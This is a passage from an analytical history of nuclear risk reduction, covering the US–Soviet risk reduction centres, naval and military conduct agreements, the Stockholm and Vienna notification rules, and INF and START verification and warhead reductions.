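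At Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev asked experts to study the idea of risk reduction centres. The negotiations that followed were short. The official history published with the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the 1987 agreement lists informal meetings on three days in 1986 and formal ones on three days in 1987. Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement on 15 September 1987, and the centres opened on 1 April 1988.

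What opened was much narrower than what the senators had proposed:

| | Proposed, 1983–1986 | In operation, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock work | Watching for events that could lead to a nuclear incident | Sending and receiving messages |
| Crises | Expert contact during nuclear terrorism or a similar emergency | No crisis-management role |
| Talks | Dialogue on doctrine, forces and activities | A meeting at least once a year on how the centres function |
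| Direction | Annual meetings of foreign and defence ministers | Each government runs its own centre |

Reagan's directive (White House, 1988) put the American centre in the State Department, with a deputy staff director from the Pentagon. The Soviet centre was in the Ministry of Defence.

### Who narrowed the plan

Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan White House had cut the plan down to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite Barry Blechman's *A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk* (1988) and Mitchell Reiss's *Crisis Management Mechanisms* (1989) for this suspicion, and counter it with two CIA reports from the time of the talks. According to the reports, the American delegation suggested various roles for the centres, including notice of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters.

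The CIA reports were secret when the agency wrote them, so they were hardly an attempt to win over the critics. But they settle only part of the dispute. Moscow refused to exchange notice of exercises, but such notice is still only notification, so the refusal does not show that Washington ever pressed for crisis management or talks on doctrine. Reagan's directive ruled out a crisis-management role for the American centre. Each government probably removed something from the centres' role. Moscow kept conventional forces out, and the White House had little reason to want another crisis channel because it already had the hotline and its embassies.

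Gottemoeller and Zhukov also argue that the plan's core survived. Blechman and Krepon had expected most of the work to be technical and to take place before a crisis, and had advised against using the centres to settle disputes. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a joint crisis room, but they had also hoped that the staffs would go on to plan together for emergencies such as nuclear terrorism. Instead, the centres expanded by handling new kinds of notification, which the 1987 agreement allowed the two governments to add.

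### How a notification travels

The agreement's two protocols, which the American ambassador Max Friedersdorf (1988) sent to the Conference on Disarmament in a *Letter Dated 8 March 1988*, describe the equipment in detail. In the early years, notice of a Soviet missile test would have reached Washington like this:

1. Staff in Moscow put the details into a format that both governments had agreed in advance.
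2. Operators in the two capitals typed short messages to each other on a separate circuit, the orderwire, to check that both ends were ready.
3. A device encrypted the facsimile by combining it with random data from a floppy disk. Each government supplied the other with the key material through its embassy.
4. Moscow sent the notice by satellite, in Russian.
5. Staff in Washington translated it at once and passed it to the agencies that needed it.
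6. If the Americans had to reply, they did so in English over the same link.

No senior official has to approve a routine notice or pick up a telephone, because the governments have already agreed to send such notices. The centres' first task was to give notice of certain missile launches under agreements of 1971 and 1972, and a May 1988 agreement covered launches more broadly. Either side may also send other messages as a "display of good will", so the centres can be used for events nobody foresaw. The staff test the line every two hours and get an answer from a person at the other end.

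### What the message counts show

The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. On its tenth anniversary a State Department official said it had "sent and received 15,000 notifications", which could be the total for the decade. The Federation of American Scientists gives 15,000 as the figure for 1997 alone. The annual figure is more plausible, because 15,000 over ten years would average fewer messages a year than in the first year, even though the number of agreements had grown from two to about 20. The later figure also includes messages to and from many countries besides Russia, so the growth is a poor measure of how much Washington and Moscow told each other.

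The largest stream of messages between the two capitals came from New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic weapons, which produced more than 25,000 notifications. Jody Daniel, the American centre's director, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov the figures for 2017 to 2022. Adding incoming and outgoing messages together gives these totals for the main agreements:

| Agreement | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
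|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 2,207 | 2,420 | 2,368 | 2,120 | 1,704 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document (military activity in Europe) | 1,643 | 1,784 | 1,918 | 1,124 | 1,276 | 1,597 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 1,191 | 1,158 | 1,024 | 957 | 925 | 899 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 1,001 | 647 | 1,004 | 578 | – | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 132 | 131 | 171 | 118 | 113 | 199 |
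| Hague Code of Conduct (missiles) | 46 | 48 | 44 | 131 | 132 | 180 |

More than half of the centre's messages in these years concerned matters other than nuclear weapons, mostly conventional forces in Europe. Service and miscellaneous messages, which would presumably include any improvised warning, never exceeded 27 a year. The count clearly excludes the tests sent every two hours, since those alone would exceed 4,000 a year.

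The number of messages depends mostly on which treaties are in force, though Gottemoeller and Zhukov take the figures as evidence of a reliable service. When the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, for example, the number fell by hundreds a year, regardless of whether the risk of nuclear war had changed.

### An alert explained, and a rocket nobody had heard of

On 11 September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, American forces moved to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Russian officers were likely to notice, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the risk reduction centre to tell Russia about the change and explain that it was "not directed at Russia".

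This is the best public evidence that the NRRCs can do more than deliver treaty paperwork. A rival might misread an alert, and the usual channel had failed. But it was an easy test in one respect, because relations were fairly good. Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush to offer help, and Moscow would probably have worked out the reason for the alert from the television news. We do not know how Russian officers would have taken the same message during a confrontation with the United States.

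The Norwegian rocket incident of January 1995 is the usual example of what can happen when a warning doesn't reach the right people. Scientists in Norway launched a Black Brant XII, a large research rocket, and Russian radar crews took it for a possible attack. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but for unknown reasons the notice never reached the defence ministry or the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the incident perhaps one of the closest calls so far. They write that President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert, and that he and his senior commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases through which they could authorise a launch.

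That description may overstate the danger. Podvig writes that in the Soviet period the leadership would normally wait for nuclear explosions before giving the order to fire. If Russia still followed that procedure, Yeltsin was several steps from a launch even with the briefcase open. The failure was still serious, because a letter that went missing inside his own government left a president considering whether to fire.

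Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have arrived if Norway and Russia had routed it through the Russian risk reduction centre. This is reasonable because the centre is part of the defence ministry, so the message would not have had to pass between ministries, where it was lost. But it would still have had to get from the centre to the radar crews, and nobody can be sure that it would have done so in time. The incident is better evidence for a single office with a duty to pass on such notices than for a faster link between capitals.

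### The warning centre that never opened

A notification does not help if the sender forgets to send it or the recipient loses it. Alternatively, both sides can look at the same launch data. In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share information from their early warning systems, and in June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have worked there together with data from both countries' systems. A Russian officer puzzled by a rocket over Norway could have asked an American colleague what the American satellites showed.

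The two militaries had already tried something similar. Over the New Year of 2000, when both governments worried that the date change might disrupt their computers, Russian and American officers sat together at an air force base in Colorado and watched for false warnings. The permanent centre never opened. Negotiators got stuck on taxes and liability for damage, and relations between the two countries worsened before they could resolve these issues. The agreement therefore did not reduce the risk, although it had presidential backing and addressed a fault that had alarmed a head of state five years earlier.

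### Messages about deliberate acts

In 2016 President Obama reportedly used the hotline to warn Putin about Russian interference in American elections (Simon and Simon 2020). The message may instead have gone through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had carried American and Russian notices about cyber incidents since 2013. Neither channel suited the message well, because both exist mainly to clear up misunderstandings and Obama was objecting to something he believed Russia was doing on purpose. Delivering the warning reliably could not give Moscow a reason to heed it.

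Russia's war in Ukraine has posed the same problem on a larger scale. Russian leaders made veiled nuclear threats, and when Putin put his nuclear forces on a "special" regime of duty at the start of the invasion, the United States left its own alert level unchanged and postponed a missile test. Meanwhile, the centres kept working. In 2022 Russia sent 891 notifications under New START, up from 677 the year before, and the United States sent 1,182. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but the United States kept sending notifications until June, hoping that Russia would resume. Both governments said they would keep announcing ballistic missile launches, and in May 2023 a Russian deputy foreign minister confirmed that the two sides still tested their channels.

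The link lasted through the worst relations since the early 1980s, which is impressive. Each side learned from the notices where some of the other's strategic weapons were, when a wrong guess could have been very dangerous. But Russia could make nuclear threats while keeping the channel open, and it could stop most of the traffic by suspending one treaty.

### Judging the centres

Gottemoeller and Zhukov conclude that the centres have reduced the risk of miscalculation and misunderstanding, but concede that there is "little public evidence" that the centres are the reason no inadvertent nuclear escalation has taken place. Their case rests on the message of September 2001 and on the Norwegian incident, in which nobody used the centres. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, which gives her unusual knowledge of the system and a stake in its reputation. The 1987 agreement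 keeps all communications confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, so there may be successes and failures that outsiders don't know about.

Blechman's phrase "a minimal reduction of a major risk" expresses a different complaint, that the two governments settled for too little. Later events partly support him. The centres took on many new agreements but never became a place for talks on nuclear doctrine, and in 2023 Gottemoeller and Zhukov themselves proposed returning to that part of the 1983 plan. But the centres' modest remit may have helped them survive. Technical staff who exchange forms have less to quarrel about than officials discussing nuclear strategy, and their governments had little to gain from closing the link in 2022.

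The most far-reaching doubt is whether Russia's deliberate manipulation of nuclear risk means that risk reduction has failed. Gottemoeller and Zhukov raise this question, citing Heather Williams's *What We Got Wrong about Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2022), and reply that the centres' designers never meant them to deal with deliberate threats. That is a reasonable defence of the centres, but it does not answer Williams's question for anyone who expected better communication to make nuclear war unlikely in general. To judge how well the centres do their more limited job, Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how quickly staff translate a routine message and get it to other agencies. We could not infer from this how far the risk had fallen, but we could learn whether a notice like Norway's could reach a radar crew before the crew detected the rocket.

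## Advance notice and rules for military activity

The hotline and the risk reduction centers carry messages, but other agreements determine what each side must report and how its forces should behave when they meet. The main ones are the Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972), the Stockholm Document (1986), and the American-Soviet agreements on missile launches (1988) and dangerous military activities (1989). All four are confidence-building measures, meant to stop a ship's captain, a radar officer or a general staff from mistaking other activity for an attack.

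### Encounters at sea

During the 1960s American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea, deliberately bumping ships and flying mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes by the American aircraft carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, and everyone aboard the bomber died, as Pedrozo recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012).

The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. After that, naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical subject and the lack of political attention. John Warner, then secretary of the navy and later one of the two senators behind the risk reduction centers, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

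Under its rules, a ship watching another must stay far enough away not to endanger it. Ships must keep clear of the other side's formations and of carriers launching aircraft. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Each side must also announce, usually three to five days ahead, any action that might endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas. Eleven other NATO members later signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

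Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of conduct and has opposed fixed distances ever since. A U.S. Naval Institute article argues that fixed distances might help, because American captains must defend their ships against "demonstrated hostile intent" and cannot easily judge the intent of a jet passing low overhead. Russian attack aircraft made several such passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in April 2016.

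There is no penalty for breaking the rules. A navy that believes the other side has broken them complains through a naval attaché, and officers from both sides discuss the incidents at a yearly meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a case from April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The US Navy had sent a landing ship, the USS Harlan County, to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in about a week. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might call this a breach and demand new negotiations, and that the meeting was the place to seek redress. The American officers went, but turned down the usual lavish entertainment.

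In 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman offered more direct evidence of better behavior than the mere fact that meetings continued. He told reporters that the Americans would raise a recurring form of harassment at the next meeting "and those practices stopped." The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained.

Pedrozo reports that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. His figures come from a 2009 article by a retired American admiral, and he does not explain what counted as an incident. Better relations in the early 1970s could account for part of the fall. But no serious incident occurred in 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. In 1985, after years of bad relations, Lehman still described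 incidents as "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement probably contributed to the decline.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not prevent Soviet ships from bumping American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. The Americans were claiming a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters, so the dispute was over law rather than seamanship. The two countries later negotiated a common interpretation of the right of passage.

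### The Stockholm Document

On land, the main fear was that an army would assemble for an exercise and then attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops, but within the Soviet Union the promise applied only to a strip 250 kilometres deep along its European borders. A new conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984. For 18 months the delegates argued mainly over whether to adopt the declarations Moscow wanted or the concrete measures NATO wanted, according to the historical introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. Their mandate required them to finish by 19 September 1986, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and finished on the 22nd.

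From January 1987 the new rules applied to all of Europe as far east as the Urals. States had to give 42 days' notice of activities "in the field" at or above these levels, and to invite observers to the larger ones:

| Activity | Notice required from | Observers required from |
|---|---|---|
| Land exercise, or transfer or concentration of troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if organised as a division or at least two brigades or regiments | 17,000 troops |
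| Amphibious landing or parachute drop | 3,000 troops | 5,000 troops |

Every 15 November, each state also had to send the others a calendar of its notifiable activities for the coming year. It could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar listed it. If the exercise involved more than 75,000 troops, the state had to inform the others a year before that calendar was due. NATO had wanted a lower threshold for notice. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted a negotiator who said too much had been achieved for the talks to fail over "a couple of thousand men."

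Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other state had no right to refuse. It had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. They could survey the area for 48 hours from the ground, the air or both. A dispute over the reasons for the request could not delay the inspection. However, no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and states could keep inspectors out of military installations.

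This was a major change for the Soviet Union. Soviet governments had long treated foreign inspectors as spies, and the arms agreements of the 1970s had left each side to check on the other with its own satellites. Now NATO officers could choose an area of Soviet territory where they suspected an unannounced exercise and be there within days. Moscow did not signal that it would accept inspections until the late summer of 1986, and before then it was unclear whether the conference would produce anything substantial. American officers carried out the first inspection on Soviet soil, near Minsk, in August 1987.

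Some armies planned their exercises around the thresholds. Critics in the Warsaw Pact complained that West Germany had reduced its divisional exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 men, just too few to require notice. The rules allowed this, and it may have been a benefit in itself, because a smaller exercise is less useful as cover for an invasion.

In 1990 the same states replaced the Stockholm Document with the Vienna Document, and in 1992 they lowered the threshold for notice to 9,000 troops.

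### A day's notice of a missile

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* describes the gaps that earlier agreements had left in the notice of missile tests. A 1971 agreement required each side to announce launches that would leave its own territory in the direction of the other, so the Soviet Union did not have to announce tests that ended on its own Kamchatka peninsula. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required warnings about dangerous areas at sea, but these did not have to mention a missile.

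President Reagan proposed advance notice of every strategic launch in 1982, and negotiators wrote it into the draft of START. In May 1988, three years before that treaty was signed, the United States suggested a separate agreement on launch notice. The two foreign ministers signed it on 31 May, less than a month later, after the measure had been delayed for six years as part of the larger treaty.

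Under the 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice is valid for four days, and the sender does not have to report a cancellation or a delay within that time. For a launch from a submarine, the sender may name only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's position secret. Either side can ask for consultations if it suspects a breach, and can leave the agreement with a year's warning. A false notice would be poor cover for a first strike, because a first strike would involve hundreds of missiles.

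Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that the agreement still operates, and they treat it as a model of how technical measures can survive extreme tension. They find that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The agreement's survival is evidence that both governments find the notices worth sending, but it doesn't measure how many alarms the notices have prevented.

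### Accidents between armed forces

The heads of the two armed forces signed a further agreement in June 1989, published as the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990). It covers four things that troops might do near the other side's forces in peacetime:

- entering the other country by mistake or in an emergency
- using a laser that could injure people or damage equipment
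- hampering the other side's forces in a "special caution area" that both governments have designated
- interfering with the other side's command networks in a way that could cause harm

The annexes list radio frequencies, signals and phrases for each case. A pilot who strays across the border must try to contact the other side, then follow its instructions to leave or to land at a given place. After landing, the pilot must receive proper care and a chance to contact his own defence attaché. Troops who intend to use a dangerous laser must try to warn the other side first, but the agreement sets no minimum notice. Senior officers exchange information about incidents through the attachés, and a joint commission meets at least once a year to consider compliance.

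The pact deals only with unintentional acts by military forces. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*, officials said it was not aimed at cases like the 1983 shooting down of the Korean airliner, in which a Soviet pilot deliberately fired on a civilian aircraft.

### Would NATO have had to report Able Archer?

If all these agreements had been in force in November 1983, NATO could still have held Able Archer without announcing it. The Stockholm Document's notice rule is based on the number of troops in the field, and most of the troops in a command-post exercise are simulated. The U.S. Department of Defense's September 1989 *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* comes closer because it deals with nuclear forces. But it requires 14 days' notice of only one major exercise a year that includes heavy bombers, and Washington could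 have announced a different one. The launch agreement would not have applied because NATO fired no missiles.

The Stockholm rules could, however, have applied to the airlift earlier that autumn, because they cover troops who arrive from outside Europe. The Los Angeles Times listed American agreement to report such flights among the late Western concessions. The 19,000 soldiers who flew in under radio silence exceeded the troop thresholds for both notice and observers. If they belonged to a division or at least two brigades, the United States would have had to announce their arrival 42 days ahead, and the European country where they assembled would have had to invite Soviet observers.

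The rules would not have covered the Soviet air force alert either. Loading weapons onto aircraft at their own bases is not an exercise by land forces, and the Stockholm Document requires information on air sorties only when they are part of such an exercise. NATO could have asked for an inspection, but the Soviet Union could have kept the inspectors out of the airfields.

The agreements would therefore have made the troop movements more visible, but not the practice of nuclear release or the arming of Soviet aircraft. Troop numbers are a sensible measure of preparations for a tank invasion, which needs large forces that are hard to hide. Far fewer people can carry out a nuclear strike, so troop numbers are a poor measure of preparations for one.

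### Surprise exercises and the attacks on Ukraine

Armies sometimes test their readiness by ordering an exercise without telling the troops beforehand. The Stockholm Document exempted these exercises from its requirement of 42 days' notice. A state had to report one only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. The Vienna Document kept this exemption.

On 26 February 2014, President Putin ordered a surprise exercise by about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, just before Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea. Early in March, armed men turned back unarmed military observers whom Ukraine had invited under the Vienna Document.

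Before the invasion of February 2022, Russia massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine. The Vienna Document can require notice of a troop concentration even without an exercise, but the threshold applies to a "single activity", so a government can claim that it is conducting several smaller ones. Ukraine invoked a procedure in the document that required Russia to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Russia neither answered nor attended the meeting that followed. Meanwhile, it announced that a joint exercise in Belarus would end on 20 February. The troops stayed, and on 24 February Russian forces attacked from Belarus towards Kyiv.

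*Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, claimed that no state could now mass forces "for whatever purpose" without promptly being held to account and inspected. In 2022 the procedures were in place, but nobody could make Russia follow them. Other governments could see the Russian build-up by satellite, so a lack of information was not the main problem. SIPRI (2019), a Stockholm research institute, noted that the huge armies facing each other in Central Europe during the Cold War had shaped how Europeans thought about these measures. It added that measures designed for particular localities had achieved little.

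### The case for and against such measures

Critics argue that confidence-building measures work only between states that do not want war. Winkler replies that the negotiators of 1972 had times of tension in mind, when other governments might take a commander's mistake for an act of war. The critics are right that none of these agreements could have stopped a deliberate attack, but the rules at sea addressed the danger of accidental war between governments that both wanted peace. A review of Winkler's book from the US Air Force's Air University reports that navies have cooperated partly because of political tension.

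But wanting to avoid war is not always enough. Pedrozo advised against a similar naval agreement with China because the United States and China disagree about the law of the sea, whereas the Americans and Soviets both wanted free access to the oceans. He also noted that most Chinese harassment of American ships came from civilian agencies and fishing boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

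Some states also have more to lose from openness than others. Alberque and colleagues report that China has refused a formal launch notification agreement with the United States because it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering. The Soviet Union resisted inspection for similar reasons. China did notify the United States before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024, but doing so did not oblige it to give notice of later tests.

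A more serious objection is that an aggressor can use a notice to make an attack look routine, as Russia did with the exercise in Belarus. A government that relied on notices alone would be easier to surprise. Most governments also watch with their own satellites and radars, so a false notice is less dangerous to them. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), which applies confidence-building measures to AI, describes them as voluntary and non-binding. The 1972 and 1988 agreements are formally binding, but a state that suspects a breach of either can do little more than complain, ask for talks or withdraw.

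## Cutting the arsenals: the INF Treaty, START and the 1991 initiatives

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union went beyond notices and rules of conduct and began to destroy missiles. By 2026 the world had about a sixth as many nuclear warheads as at the peak in 1986. The risk probably did not fall by as much, because the number of weapons affects how destructive a nuclear war would be more than how likely it is.

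### The missiles in Europe

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile, truck-mounted missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 by planning to station American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. By the time of the INF Treaty, the United States had 120 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 309 cruise missiles there, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019), the official history of the American inspectors.

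President Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up intermediate-range missiles, but Soviet leaders found the proposal unacceptable. Gorbachev agreed in 1987, and the two governments widened the ban to cover missiles based anywhere in the world and with ranges down to 500 kilometres.

A worldwide ban was easier to check than a ceiling because, once both sides had destroyed their stocks, a single missile found anywhere would be a violation. The treaty covered all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, so inspectors did not have to look inside a warhead to decide whether a missile was banned.

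### From a list to a factory gate

Verification began when the two governments exchanged data on the number, location and dimensions of their missiles, launchers and support vehicles. The Soviet Union declared 130 sites and the United States 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Treaty Mission*.

On 1 July 1988, thirty days after the treaty took effect, teams of ten inspectors began checking these declarations in "baseline inspections". General Vladimir Medvedev, whose risk reduction center in Moscow also ran the Soviet inspections, described the routine to a Soviet newspaper. A team landed at an agreed airport and had up to 24 hours to name the site it wanted to see. Its hosts then had nine hours to get it there, which left them little time to hide anything, and the team could inspect for up to 24 hours. In 60 days the Americans carried out 114 of these inspections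 and the Soviets 31, and together they recorded 7,681 items, the Federation of American Scientists reports. Another team from each country measured and weighed a randomly chosen missile of each type, so that later inspectors could tell banned equipment from permitted.

The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes how crews then blew up, burned or cut in half most of the missiles. American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination, from the first SS-20 in July 1988 to the last in May 1991. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. The treaty let each side remove and keep a missile's nuclear device before destroying the missile, so it eliminated the means of delivering warheads but not the warheads themselves.

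Inspectors also had to make sure the missiles did not come back. They visited each base after it closed, and each side could then make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five.

The most unusual step was to post inspectors permanently outside a factory. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and now assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked so much like a stage of the SS-20 that analysts could not reliably tell from satellite images which missile was leaving the plant. Up to 30 Americans therefore lived beside the plant and watched its gate day and night, though they could not go inside. American negotiators had pressed particularly hard for this right, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor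 plant in Magna, Utah.

In March 1990 the arrangement at Votkinsk nearly broke down. The Americans wanted to X-ray a missile in its railcar with a new machine, CargoScan, but Soviet officials had not yet accepted that it was ready for use. American inspectors watched the railcar for more than a week. On 9 March the Soviets took it away, and two more missiles left the plant without an X-ray. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to the plant. After five days of talks they agreed on changes to the procedure, and the machine was in use by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors still had some check on the three missiles that left without an X-ray, because they had opened the first one's canister and measured the other two railcars by hand.

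In January 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* called on-site inspection "oversold" and warned that it could prove to be the treaty's main weakness. General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, said in an interview quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure* that it was not "an anytime/anywhere regime" and could raise confidence only about the sites his teams visited. The treaty gave them no right to search a forest or an unlisted warehouse, so finding a missile there was left to satellites and spies. But a secret force would have needed bases, crews and spare parts, and the treaty also banned test flights, so its owners could not have been sure that old missiles still worked. The inspections were therefore good at ruling out a large hidden force, but not a handful of missiles.

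The treaty also needed the consent of countries that had not signed it, because many of the missiles were based on their territory. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria had short-range missiles of their own and destroyed them between 1991 and 2002 without INF inspectors.

### START and the rules for counting

START, signed in July 1991 and later called START I, limited the long-range weapons that the two countries aimed at each other's territory. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union could keep 154 of its heaviest missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*.

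A warhead was accountable under START if the rules attributed it to a missile or bomber, whether or not it was there. Inspectors found it hard to see how many warheads a missile really carried, so the treaty assigned a fixed number to each missile type. The two governments also exchanged the data that missiles broadcast during test flights, which helped each work out the most a type could carry. START therefore limited the warheads each side could deliver, which is the number an opponent has to plan for. This number could be far from the number actually deployed. In July 2009 the United States declared more than 5,900 deployed warheads under these rules, when the Pentagon put the true figure below 2,200 (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019).

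The rest of the verification followed the INF pattern on a larger scale. Inspectors first checked the declared data at 72 former Soviet and 35 American facilities, and START provided for 12 types of inspection and continuous monitoring of plants that assembled mobile missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists. New START, the 2010 treaty, kept the data exchange and the inspections but also required each side to declare the actual number of warheads on each missile, which inspectors could verify. American inspectors no longer stood at the gate of Russia's missile factory. Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

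According to a Russian statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute, Russia had cut its force to 1,136 missiles and bombers with 5,518 accountable warheads by the final deadline of 5 December 2001. The United States and the Soviet Union had each started with more than 10,000 warheads.

START did not limit nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, or warheads in storage. Gorbachev had wanted the treaty to include the cruise missiles, but Washington agreed only to a promise, with no inspections, that neither side would deploy more than 880 of them. According to von Hippel, the United States has kept enough warheads in reserve, and enough spare room on its missiles, to double its deployed warheads relatively quickly.

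### Two speeches and a law

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but it raised the question of who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country fell apart. Many of these were short-range weapons that the army, navy and air force kept at bases across the Soviet Union. No treaty limited them, and negotiating one would have taken years.

On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all of its short-range nuclear weapons and asked Gorbachev to do the same. Von Hippel reports that American forces removed more than 3,000 artillery shells, short-range missiles and bombs from allied countries but left hundreds of bombs in Europe. The US Navy took its nuclear cruise missiles off its ships and attack submarines, which closed much of the gap START had left two months earlier. On 5 October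 Gorbachev promised in return to take nuclear weapons away from Soviet ground forces, though Moscow kept about 3,500 short-range warheads for its navy, air force and air defences. Both presidents also took their heavy bombers off daily alert.

These exchanges, now known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, took eight days. Moving that fast meant that neither side declared how many weapons it had or let the other count them. Even now, von Hippel puts Russia's short-range warheads at about 1,500, while the Federation of American Scientists has published an estimate of 1,794, and inspectors cannot check either figure. But the initiatives removed the weapons most exposed to loss of control. A nuclear artillery shell near the front line is handled by many people, and a commander about to be overrun has a reason to use it before he loses it.

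The Soviet Union dissolved that December, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Two weeks earlier Bush had signed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, the United States supplied safer containers and railcars for moving warheads, helped build secure storage, and paid for equipment to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines. American officials could check how the recipients used the aid. By December 2001 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had no nuclear weapons left on their territory, according to a statement by Secretary of State Colin Powell published by the Federation of American Scientists.

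The programme addressed theft and loss of control, which an arms treaty between two stable governments could mostly leave out. It also helped Russia carry out the START cuts, since destroying missiles safely is expensive and the Russian government had very little money.

### Counting the warheads

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,187 by the start of 2026, according to the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Von Hippel's figure of about 60,000 for the American and Soviet arsenals in 1986 is compatible with this estimate. Some of the difference comes from other countries' weapons, and much of it probably comes from warheads awaiting dismantlement. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026), which relies on the same researchers, includes these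 retired warheads in the world total but not in the figures for individual countries.

| Estimated warheads, early 2026 | World | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intact warheads, including retired ones | 12,187 | 5,420 | 5,042 |
| Military stockpile | 9,745 | 4,400 | 3,700 |
| Deployed on missiles or at bases | 4,012 | 1,796 | 1,770 |

The researchers work from official statements, historical records, occasional leaks, each country's observed missiles and aircraft, and estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has made. The American figures are the most reliable, because Washington declassified the size of its stockpile, which was 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. Most other countries' figures are much less certain. The matching world total from the Swedish institute SIPRI is not independent confirmation, because two of the same researchers wrote its chapter,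 Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*.

The treaties required only part of this decline. Fully loaded, the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty would have carried about 4,000 warheads, 6 percent of the 1986 total. START limited deployed strategic weapons, and no treaty has required either country to dismantle a warhead. Most of the decline happened because Washington and Moscow chose to scrap warheads they no longer needed.

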